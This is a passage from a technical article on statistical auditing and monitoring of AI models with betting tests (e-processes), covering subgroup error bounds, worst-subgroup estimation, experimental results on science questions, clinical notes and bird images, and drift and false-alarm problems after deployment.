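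Certifying every subgroup takes 398 notes, only slightly more than the 20 × 19 = 380 needed to clear 20 separate groups of 5% each when the auditor bets that the model makes no errors. However, the overall test allows far fewer errors. A model with 97% accuracy on each of the 20 groups will eventually pass the group-by-group test if the auditor bets less aggressively, but it has no realistic chance of passing the overall test.

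An auditor who already has a large pool of notes may be able to bound the overall error rate more efficiently. *CELEUS* (2026) lets the auditor choose which cases to grade based on earlier results. It converts each grade into an estimate whose expected value is the pool's average risk. It then bets against every candidate value of that average and discards a value once the bets against it have made enough money. The remaining range is valid at every moment, so the auditor can stop when its upper end falls below 0.75%. The conclusion then covers every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the pool.

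### Why random errors look like fixed ones

The 0.75% requirement seems harsh. A model that makes random errors on 1% of its answers, regardless of the note, is 99% accurate on every subgroup, yet it would pass the 398-note test only 1.8% of the time. Without further assumptions, no valid test that uses one answer per note can do much better.

Suppose the population consists of a billion different notes, and compare two models. An erratic model has a 1% chance of getting a note wrong each time it reads it. A repeatable model always gets certain notes wrong and the rest right, where the notes it gets wrong were chosen once at random, each independently with a 1% chance.

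Unlike the erratic model, the repeatable model has a failure mode, because its scattered errors all fit into one 5% subgroup. But as long as the auditor never draws the same note twice, the two models' grades follow the same distribution, because each new note has a 1% chance of an error regardless of what happened before and how the auditor chose the subgroup.

The smallest subgroup the auditor may draw from contains 50 million notes, so the chance of drawing any note twice in 400 draws is at most 0.16%. A valid test passes the repeatable model at most 5% of the time, averaged over the possible coin flips, so it passes the erratic model at most 5.16% of the time. In a larger population, the difference between the two limits is smaller.

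The same argument applies to any model with an overall error rate above 0.75%. We can imagine a repeatable twin that matches the model's error rate on every kind of note, but for which whether it errs on each note is fixed in advance. The twin has a failure mode, and the auditor can't tell it apart from the model. Therefore, only the overall error rate matters for a test that allows every subgroup and assumes nothing about the model.

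#### Asking twice

An auditor can partly overcome this limit by giving the model the same note more than once. If the erratic model gets a note wrong, it will probably get it right the second time, while the repeatable model will fail again.

Suppose the auditor draws random notes, runs the model twice on each, and records a double error when both answers are wrong. If the two runs are independent, the error rate on any subgroup is at most the square root of (double-error rate/ε). For this bound to be at most 15%, the double-error rate must be at most 0.05 × 0.15² = 0.1125%. To show that it is, the auditor needs 2,662 notes without a double error. The erratic model has a double-error rate of 0.01%, so it passes 77% of the time.

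This requires more notes, but the clinician needs to grade the second answer only when the first is wrong. It doesn't help with a model that always gives the same answer, and it would be misleading if the second run reused a stored result from the first.

### The same limit for prediction intervals

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) had already described this problem in a different setting in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Standard methods can guarantee, with no assumptions about the data, that 95% of these ranges are right on average over all patients. But the ranges might always be wrong for patients under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

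Barber and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, that the ranges are right at least 95% of the time in every subgroup with a prevalence of at least 10%. An easy way to meet it is to widen the ranges until they are right 99.5% of the time overall. The permitted overall error rate falls from 5% to 0.10 × 5% = 0.5%, just as the hospital's falls from 15% to 0.05 × 15% = 0.75%.

They then prove that no method can do substantially better if it has to work for every possible population and no two patients are exactly alike. The average range must be about as wide as in the easy solution. (The exact bound also allows for methods that sometimes give an empty range and make up for it with a wider one at other times, which doesn't make the ranges more useful.)

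The proof also compares a population with a very long list of patients drawn from it. A set of patients on the list could happen to consist entirely of people with extreme outcomes. A sample of ordinary size hardly ever contains the same patient twice, so a method can't distinguish sampling from the list from sampling from the population. It therefore has to protect even groups that someone could define only after seeing the outcomes. Repeatable errors cause this same problem in an audit.

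Their theorem concerns the width of prediction ranges, not audits, so it doesn't prove the limit for the hospital's test. But the two arguments have the same structure, and both lead to the same remedy of restricting which subgroups count.

### How much a restriction has to rule out

Barber and colleagues suggest counting only subgroups of similar patients, or groups fixed in advance. They measure the richness of a collection of subgroups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the collection can split in every possible way. If each patient is a point in d-dimensional space and each subgroup is everyone on one side of a flat boundary, the VC dimension is d + 1.

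They show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is as demanding as one for all subgroups if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of patients with known outcomes. For example, a hospital might turn each patient's record into an embedding of 768 numbers and consider every subgroup with a flat boundary. The VC dimension is then 769, so with 383 patients or fewer, restricting the stronger guarantee to these subgroups makes it no less demanding.

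If the VC dimension of the subgroups is well below δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of patients and δ is the minimum subgroup prevalence, one method gives ranges nearly as narrow as possible for its type. With 10,000 patients and δ at 5%, δn/(ln n)² is about 6. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but it suggests that even 10,000 patients support guarantees only for fairly simple subgroups.

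### Estimating the worst subgroup from chosen attributes

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only subgroups based on attributes the evaluator has chosen. The erratic and repeatable models are then equally acceptable, as long as their errors are unrelated to those attributes.

Their method then estimates how badly the model does on the worst subgroup of a given size. It needs a random sample of graded cases and works in two stages.

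1. Split the sample into several parts. Using all but one part, train a second model to predict the audited model's loss from the attributes.
2. On the remaining part, find the ε share of cases with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions.
3. Correct this average by adding the average difference between the actual and predicted losses of the same cases.
4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the results.

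Suppose the hospital grades 1,000 random notes. The second model predicts an average error rate of 30% on the 50 notes it ranks worst, but the model being tested got 40% of them wrong. The correction adds 10 percentage points to the predicted error rate, so the estimated accuracy on the worst 5% is 60%. Together, the two stages amount to measuring performance on the notes that the second model ranks worst. The other 950 notes help train the second model but provide little direct information about the worst subgroup, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

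The error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for a simple average, where n is the number of graded cases. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases. Li and colleagues prove that this rate holds even when the second model improves more slowly, as long as its largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3) and some technical conditions hold. They also give bounds for finite samples, in which the errors are divided by the subgroup size ε, so at ε = 0.05 they are multiplied by 20.

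The correction can't fix a poor ranking. If only half of the 50 notes ranked worst are awkward and the rest are ordinary, the estimated accuracy will be about 76% instead of 60%. If the ranking is no better than chance, the estimate will be about 90%, and the model will seem robust. So the method relies on the second model to rank the notes well, much as a passed audit relies on a consistent auditor.

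The evaluator can also estimate the certificate of robustness by repeating the calculation for different subgroup sizes. The search is easy because the worst loss can only fall as the subgroups get larger.

#### What the estimates revealed

Li and colleagues used the method to compare four models that classify land use from satellite images. The sample contained 11,483 images taken up to 2013, and the attributes came from information such as location and cloud cover. The models had almost the same accuracy. One based on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, tied for the highest average loss but had the lowest loss on the worst subgroups. The researchers then tested all four models on images taken from 2016 to 2018.

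| Model | Average loss, images up to 2013 | Accuracy, images up to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The model chosen by worst-subgroup estimates did best on later images, while DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest average loss, was the least accurate. This is encouraging, but it's only one comparison of four models, and even the best was right on just 38% of the later images from Africa.

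In a second application, the researchers compared four models that recommend warfarin doses, using data on 4,788 patients. A simple linear model did about as well as more complicated ones, even on the worst 5% of patients. But for all four models, prediction losses on that subgroup were up to six times the average. An evaluator who only compared the models with each other could have missed that none of them worked well for these patients.

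### Anytime-valid versions

Li and colleagues' confidence intervals assume that the evaluator fixes the sample size in advance and draws at random. Several betting methods from 2026 drop those requirements, but for simpler problems. *CELEUS* bounds an overall average, and the methods for choosing models and settings only consider candidates listed in advance. None estimates the worst subgroup over a rich set of attributes.

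An auditor can build a partial substitute from the tests already described. The auditor trains a second model on old grades, freezes it, and uses it to mark the 5% of notes with the lowest predicted accuracy. These notes form a single named group. With the 95% guess, 27 right answers in a row on random notes from this group show that the audited model's accuracy there is at least 85%, and the auditor can check the wealth after every note.

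Turning this into a certificate for every subgroup requires a limit on the second model's errors. As before, if its average prediction error is η, accuracy on the marked notes can differ from accuracy on the truly worst 5% by up to η/ε. With η at half a percentage point, that is 10 points. The auditor would then have to show at least 95% accuracy on the marked notes, which takes 59 right answers in a row even when betting that every answer will be right.

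The difficulty is knowing η. If no two notes are alike and every subgroup counts, grading each note once can't reveal it. A predictor that expects a 1% chance of error on every note would look equally accurate whether the errors were random or always fell on the same 1% of notes. If subgroups depend only on a few attributes that many notes share, such as category and author, the auditor can estimate η by grading enough notes with each combination.

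## What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested their e-processes on science questions, clinical notes and photographs of birds. SR-LR-UI, the version that spreads its stake over possible starting points and estimates the accuracy from earlier grades, detected failures most often. But most of the weaknesses in these experiments were far more common than the hospital's awkward notes, so the results are weak evidence about detecting rare failures.

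### Science questions with simulated grades

The questions came from GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions (187 on chemistry, 142 on biology and 119 on physics). Zhou and colleagues simulated the grades instead of having an AI model answer the questions. They set the probability of a right answer for each combination of subject and education level, always making chemistry the weak subject, so they knew in advance whether a failure mode existed.

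| Setting | Accuracy on chemistry | Accuracy on biology and physics |
|---|---|---|
| Large failure | 25–40% | at least 85% |
| Medium failure | 50–75% | at least 85% |
| Small failure | 60–77% | at least 85% |
| No failure | 92–96% | at least 85% |

The thresholds q, ε and α were the same as the hospital's. Each audit started with two random questions and could use up to 250. The second test, which decides whether the model passes, started at draw 40. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 audits for each setting.

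In another version of the experiment, the auditor had no existing questions to use, so a language model wrote a bank of questions for each of nine combinations of subject and level. The auditor then chose which ones to grade.

Three of the auditors followed a fixed plan. The Stratified auditor sampled evenly from the known groups of questions. The Pre-learned auditor trained a predictor on 30 extra graded questions and used it to choose what to test. The Oracle auditor was given the location of the failure mode, so its results are a limit on what any auditor could achieve. All three used LR, the bet with a fixed guess. The adaptive auditor, which retrains its predictor after every grade, ran with each of the four e-processes.

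#### Comparing the e-processes

With the adaptive auditor, the two e-processes that estimate the accuracy generally detected more failures than the two that use a fixed guess. Spreading the stake over possible starting points helped the estimating versions but made little difference to the others, whose guess can't be refitted. Zhou and colleagues explain that SR-LR-UI can fit its estimate to the failure mode the auditor has just found, while LR-UI needs an estimate that also suits earlier draws.

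Short searches are another likely reason. In the earlier housing-notes example, spreading the stake helped the fixed bet only if the auditor had already made more than about 20 draws in the wrong place, but a random search of GPQA reaches a chemistry question after 2.4 draws on average.

#### Comparing the auditors

The adaptive auditor did much better than Stratified and Pre-learned. Zhou and colleagues report that these two rarely had enough power to detect the failure, and that models with a failure mode frequently passed their audits. These passes were formally correct because the subgroups tested after draw 40 were acceptable.

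Most of Stratified's passes probably came from the milder settings. If Stratified takes a third of its questions from each subject, the model with the large failure gets at most 80% of them right, even with perfect answers on biology and physics, so bets on right answers lose money on average. With chemistry at 77% and the other subjects at 98%, the model gets 91% right, and a bet on 91% accuracy would pass the model about 190 draws after the second test starts, just within the limit of 250.

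Oracle could reject the model's null after as few as 15 to 25 questions, which is slower than the earlier calculations suggest for the large failure. With a 70% guess, a subgroup with 25% to 40% accuracy takes about six to nine draws. With a more cautious guess of 80%, it would take about 15 to 20. All these figures are for an auditor who does not have to search for the subgroup. The paper's summary mentions conclusions from as few as 20 observations, which is in the same range, so a budget of 20 would be enough only in the best case.

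#### When the model had no failure mode

No method reported a failure mode in the no-failure setting, and the model passed at high rates. Each method ran 100 audits without a false alarm, which puts its false-alarm rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

The better auditors needed substantially more questions to pass the model. Zhou and colleagues see this as desirable because a good auditor looks for the questions on which the model does worst, and answers to those are weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. For example, an auditor that keeps testing questions the model answers with 96% accuracy, and correctly guesses that accuracy, passes the model after about 47 draws. At 92% accuracy, it needs about 133.

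Zhou and colleagues also repeated the audits with the second test starting at draw 10 and at draw 70, and the results were similar.

### Real errors in clinical notes

The second experiment used the clinical-notes pipeline, with real grades based on the human annotators' labels. The pipeline's output matched those labels least often on whether a patient was high priority (58%), who the patient's contacts were (68%) and why someone had requested a social worker (69%). It matched every time on when a patient had last used drugs.

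Zhou and colleagues set q at 0.83, and 11 of the 28 categories were below it. They ran 40 audits per method. Each audit started with 20 random comparisons and could use up to 400. The second test started at draw 40. SR-LR-UI again detected the failure most often and needed the fewest comparisons of any method except Oracle. Repeating the experiment with q at 0.85 gave similar results.

The adaptive auditor also learned to sample generally more often from categories where the model was less accurate. The rank correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed.

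This concentration saves a lot of grading. Accuracy across the 11 weak categories averages roughly 76%, so an auditor that spread its draws evenly over them would need about 190 draws to reach a wealth of 20, even with a correct guess. Accuracy on the two worst categories together is 63%, so by the same calculation the auditor would need about 26 draws there.

This is the most realistic of the three experiments, because nobody planted the errors and they are not apparent from the pipeline's overall agreement of 88%. But all 40 audits used the same pipeline and notes, so they measure only how reliably an auditor finds this one set of weaknesses. Another pipeline's weaknesses might be harder to recognise. With 40 audits, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

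The grades measure the pipeline's agreement with annotators, which may differ from its accuracy. Deciding whether a patient is high priority takes judgement, and some disagreements in that category may come from annotator mistakes or an unclear definition. The test counts every disagreement as a pipeline error.

### Birds

The third experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The audited model was ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, but its grades were again simulated, with accuracy highest for white species, moderate for darker species, and lowest for 18 black species. The auditor saw embeddings from a trained ResNet-18, started with 20 random images, and could use up to 250. Zhou and colleagues ran 40 audits per method with q at 0.85. They report trends similar to those for the science questions.

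The black species are 9% of all species, so this failure was harder to find by chance than the other two. The auditor still had an advantage, because an image model's embeddings are likely to separate black birds from white ones.

### How easy the failures were to find

The auditors looked for failure modes with a prevalence of at least 5%, but most of the actual ones were far more prevalent. The next table gives the average number of cases from the weak part in 20 random draws. For the birds, this average is based on the assumption that every species has about the same number of images.

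| Audit | Weak part | Share of all cases | Average number in 20 random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Chemistry | 42% | 8.3 |
| Clinical notes | 11 of 28 categories | 39% | 7.9 |
| Birds | 18 of 200 species | 9% | 1.8 |
| Hospital example | Awkward notes | 5% | 1.0 |

In the large-failure setting, the auditor didn't need to look for a subgroup. Even if the model answered every biology and physics question correctly, its overall accuracy would be at most 75%, so the whole set of questions is a failure mode. An auditor with a correct guess could expect to expose it with 90 random questions or fewer. The whole set is also a failure mode in part of the medium range. With chemistry at 62.5%, overall accuracy is below 85% however well the model does on the other subjects. These settings don't test the case where an adaptive audit is most useful, which is when a good average hides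 a bad subgroup.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the auditor helpful information. For each science question, its predictor received an embedding of the text along with the question's subject and level, which are the features they used to set the accuracies. In the clinical experiment, it received the definition of each category. The hospital's auditor would have no such label for the awkward notes and would have to work out from the text alone what they have in common.

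The size of the failing subgroups may also explain why the choice of m made so little difference. If the second test starts at draw 10, the auditor has nine draws to search beforehand. Nine random science questions include at least one on chemistry 99% of the time, so starting later adds little. But if a hospital is worried about awkward notes that make up 5% of the total, nine random notes include at least one only 37% of the time, compared with 86% for 39 notes and 97% for 69. For that hospital, the difference between m = 10 and m = 70 could be large.

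A harder version of the first experiment would give the model 60% accuracy on about 25 questions that share no subject or level, and 92% on the rest. An auditor could learn much more from the detection rate in that setting about β, the chance of not settling on a failure mode in time.

### What the false-alarm test covered

The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the no-failure model was better than the null hypothesis requires. Its accuracy was at least 85% on every type of question, but the null can also be true of a model with very low accuracy on a small set of questions.

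Zhou and colleagues' auditor did not follow the sampling rule on which the guarantee depends. In the experiment with existing science questions, it usually graded the question with the lowest predicted accuracy, instead of drawing one at random from a 5% subgroup, and then removed that question from the pool. An audit could use up 250 of the 448 questions this way.

In the no-failure setting, this shortcut can't cause false alarms. Whichever question the auditor picks, the model has at least an 85% chance of answering it correctly, so every bet on an error is fair or unfavourable.

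With a pocket of bad questions, the shortcut can break the guarantee. In a pool of 448, a subgroup needs 23 questions to reach 5%. Suppose the model has 45% accuracy on six questions and 100% on all the others. The worst subgroup of 23 contains those six, and its accuracy is

(6 × 0.45 + 17 × 1) / 23 = 0.857.

The null is therefore true. But if the auditor recognised the six questions and graded them first, the model would get at least five wrong 16% of the time. With a 70% guess, five errors and one right answer raise the wealth to 26, which is enough to reject. The false-alarm rate would then be 16%, more than three times the guaranteed limit.

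The auditor in the experiment would rarely do this well, because it can grade each question only once and would have to recognise the bad questions from a few similar ones. It could learn much more in a large pool with thousands of similar bad inputs. Adding a bad pocket to the no-failure simulation would be a simple way to measure the problem. Drawing at random from the worst-looking 5% would avoid the problem.

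This criticism doesn't undermine the detections, because a failure mode existed in every setting where the tests reported one. But the experiments don't show that the 5% limit holds for an auditor that picks inputs one at a time.

The experiments also don't show how much power is lost by using e-processes. Stratified and Pre-learned choose questions differently from the adaptive auditor, but they use an e-process too. A comparison with an ordinary fixed-sample test, using the same auditor and the same number of questions, would measure how much power is lost in exchange for being able to stop at any time. Zhou and colleagues tested only automated auditors and leave audits by people to future work.

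### Watching a model after its release

An audit tests one version of a model on one population, but both can change after release, and betting tests can also monitor these changes. An early use was checking whether a deployed system still treats different groups of people equally. Older fairness tests needed a fixed sample size, but with betting tests an auditor can keep collecting data and check the result at any time. Betting tests also work when some people are more likely to be sampled than others, if the auditor knows the sampling probabilities and corrects for them.

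#### Hidden subgroups

*E-FairDrift* uses e-processes for a problem closer to the hospital's, in which a deployed model gets worse for a small subgroup while its average performance still looks good. The method first finds candidate subgroups using signals such as the model's embeddings, confidence and errors, then runs a separate e-process for each. If only some cases are graded, the method chooses them using a sampling rule set before each case and corrects for the probability of selection.

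In simulated data streams, the e-process test detected harmful drift in a hidden subgroup 53% of the time when the shift was medium and 77% of the time when it was severe. It did much better than monitoring the overall average, and nearly as well as a monitor that already knew the hidden groups.

*E-FairDrift* runs many e-processes at once and uses a procedure called e-BH to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. With K subgroups, the monitor finds the largest k for which at least k of the wealths have reached K/(kα), and raises k alarms.

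With 20 subgroups and α at 5%, a single alarm therefore requires a wealth of 400. Two alarms require 200 each, and four require 100 each. If all 20 subgroups have reached a wealth of 20, the monitor can raise an alarm for all of them.

In the proof, the monitor raises k alarms, so each false one adds 1/k to the share that are false. The subgroup that triggered it has a wealth of at least K/(kα), so 1/k is at most α/K times that wealth. The share of false alarms is therefore at most α/K times the total wealth of all subgroups that haven't drifted. There are at most K of these, each with an expected wealth of at most 1, so the expected share is at most α. This holds however the subgroups overlap or depend on each other.

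This guarantee suits a team that will investigate every alarm and can accept that a few will be false. It is weaker than a limit on the chance of any false alarm. The method raised no alarms in 30 simulated streams without drift, a result *E-FairDrift* presents only as a sanity check. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%.

#### Betting on how the data will change

In the subgroup tests, the bettor always bets on the model's grades. The monitoring method of Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues lets the bettor change what it measures. This is useful for text and images, where nobody can list in advance every way the data might change.

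Before each new case, the bettor chooses a measure f that it expects to be higher if the data have changed. The monitor compares the new case with a calibration set, a collection of cases from before any change:

return = f(new case) − average of f over the calibration set.

If λ is the size of the bet, the running total M is then

new M = (1 + old M) × (1 + λ × return).

For example, a hospital might use an AI scribe, which drafts notes from recorded consultations. The bettor suspects that the drafts have become repetitive and scores each one for repetition from 0 to 1. If the calibration drafts average 0.3 and a new draft scores 0.8, the return is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the bet multiplies the total by 1.25. After seeing the result, the bettor can switch to another measure, such as missing medication names.

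Like other monitors of this kind, this one controls the average time to a false alarm, not Type I error. The hospital sets the threshold at 1,000 so that a false alarm takes at least 1,000 cases on average.

Even this guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large. If the calibration drafts happened to be less repetitive than usual, bets on repetition would be slightly favourable even if the scribe hadn't changed. The error doesn't average out over time, because the monitor reuses the same calibration set for every bet. The bettor must also choose its measures without looking at the calibration set, or it could exploit these errors. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, 30 calibration cases were enough to keep false alarms at the intended level.

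On three real datasets, including one from a deployed AI scribe, monitors that adapted their measure detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure at the same false-alarm level. When the change was simple and people could describe it in words, the fastest monitors used measures proposed by a language model. These measures also helped identify what had changed.

#### Changes in the model or in the grader

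Betting-based tests can also monitor a model's behaviour. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares a model's outputs with those of an earlier version. Under weak assumptions, the test detects any difference in the chosen behaviour once it has enough outputs, and it limits false alarms at any sample size. The hospital could use a test like this to decide when an updated model needs a new audit, though a detected difference may be harmless.

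If the hospital replaces the clinician with an AI judge to save money, the judge can change as well, and a more lenient judge would make the model seem to improve. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses an e-process on a stream of anchor cases to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system. On two datasets with 60 runs each, the e-process raised an alarm 3% of the time when nothing had changed. A rolling z-test, which applies an ordinary significance test to a moving window of recent cases, did so 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other.

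The e-process detected each of three kinds of change in 97% of runs on the first dataset and in 83% to 100% on the second. After calibration, Page–Hinkley, a classical change detector, also controlled false alarms, but it missed a subtle shift towards leniency.

### False alarms when observations depend on each other

In an audit, random sampling ensures that each bet is fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true. For a monitor that takes data in the order they arrive, this is only an assumption, and it can be badly wrong.

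Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, studied a monitor for models that forecast the next 96 values of a series such as electricity use, road traffic or weather. A second program continually corrects the forecasts based on recent errors. The monitor tracks the size of those errors and triggers a protective response if they seem to have shifted.

The monitor ranks each new error against the previous 250 and bets that the new one will rank unusually high. The bet is fair if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, because a high rank is then due to chance. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20, then starts again from 1.

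Han and Qu ran three versions of the monitor on five public data streams, with three forecasting models and three random seeds, for 135 runs in total. If the errors had been exchangeable and the usual 5% limit applied, about seven runs at most should have had an alarm. All 135 did, with between 18 and 1,340 alarms per run. On simulated exchangeable data, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so a programming mistake in the bets is unlikely to explain the alarms. Replacing the monitor with e-detectors, which control the average time to a false alarm, also produced alarms in all 135 runs.

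Some of these alarms may have been real. Han and Qu added no errors to the data, but they don't claim that the streams were stable, and weather and traffic do change. A controlled simulation is better evidence of false alarms. They fed the whole system artificial data with a fixed pattern and independent random noise, so nothing drifted, but the monitor still raised alarms in all 60 runs.

#### Where the dependence came from

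In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the alarms to two sources. The first is overlap between forecasts. The system makes a new 96-step forecast at every step, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. One surprising value therefore affects 96 error scores in a row. After one high score, the next is likely to be high too, so a bet on it is no longer fair.

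A simulation isolated this effect by computing the forecasts' error scores from the true settings, so no learning was involved. When each forecast had fresh random noise, the wealth reached the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, in line with the 5% limit. When consecutive forecasts shared noise, as they do in practice, it reached the threshold in 58 or 59 of 60. These runs used the textbook version of the monitor, without the sliding window or the restarts, so those shortcuts did not cause the alarms.

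Using only every 96th forecast removes the overlap, which restores the guarantee in the simulation without learning. On the real streams, it reduced the share of runs that reached the threshold from 63% to 3% with immediate feedback and from 67% to 4% with delayed feedback. Some of that drop may be because the monitor had far fewer observations to bet on. Han and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive and do not claim that the real data then satisfy the assumption.

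The second source is the system's learning. The correcting program estimates how noisy the data are, and its error scores are measured relative to that estimate. In the drift-free simulation, the scores rose from about 90 to 96 as the estimate settled. Each new score therefore tended to rank above the earlier ones, and the monitor registered this as a change in the data. Every version that learned the noise level, starting before the estimate had settled, raised alarms in all 60 runs, while versions that held it fixed did so in 1 to 3. Holding it fixed didn't stop the alarms on the real streams, where other forms of dependence remained.

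Repeated false alarms also made the weather forecasts worse by keeping the protective response switched on. One forecasting model's largest error was about 12 times what it was without the monitor. The other two models' corrected forecasts became so inaccurate that the runs had to stop. A hospital that automatically withdrew or retrained its model after every alarm could have a similar problem.

#### What this means for an audit

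An auditor who grades cases in the order they arrive can make the same mistake. Suppose each patient has five notes and errors depend on the patient, so the model gets all five notes right for 85% of patients and all five wrong for the rest. Its accuracy is then exactly 85%, and any failure confined to a few patients is too small to count.

If the clinician reads one patient's whole chart and the auditor bets on each note in turn, the bets after the first are no longer fair. With a 70% guess, five errors in a row bring the auditor's wealth to 32. The first patient has a 15% chance of being one the model gets wrong, so the false-alarm rate is at least 15%.

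The auditor can avoid this by drawing a new note at random from the whole subgroup for each bet. The model's errors are still clustered by patient, but the next note is equally likely to be any note in the subgroup, so the model has an 85% chance of getting it right whatever the earlier grades were. If the clinician needs to read whole charts, the auditor can instead draw patients at random and place one bet per patient, based on the average score on that patient's notes. The null hypothesis is then about average accuracy per patient, which can differ from average accuracy per note if some patients have many more notes than others.
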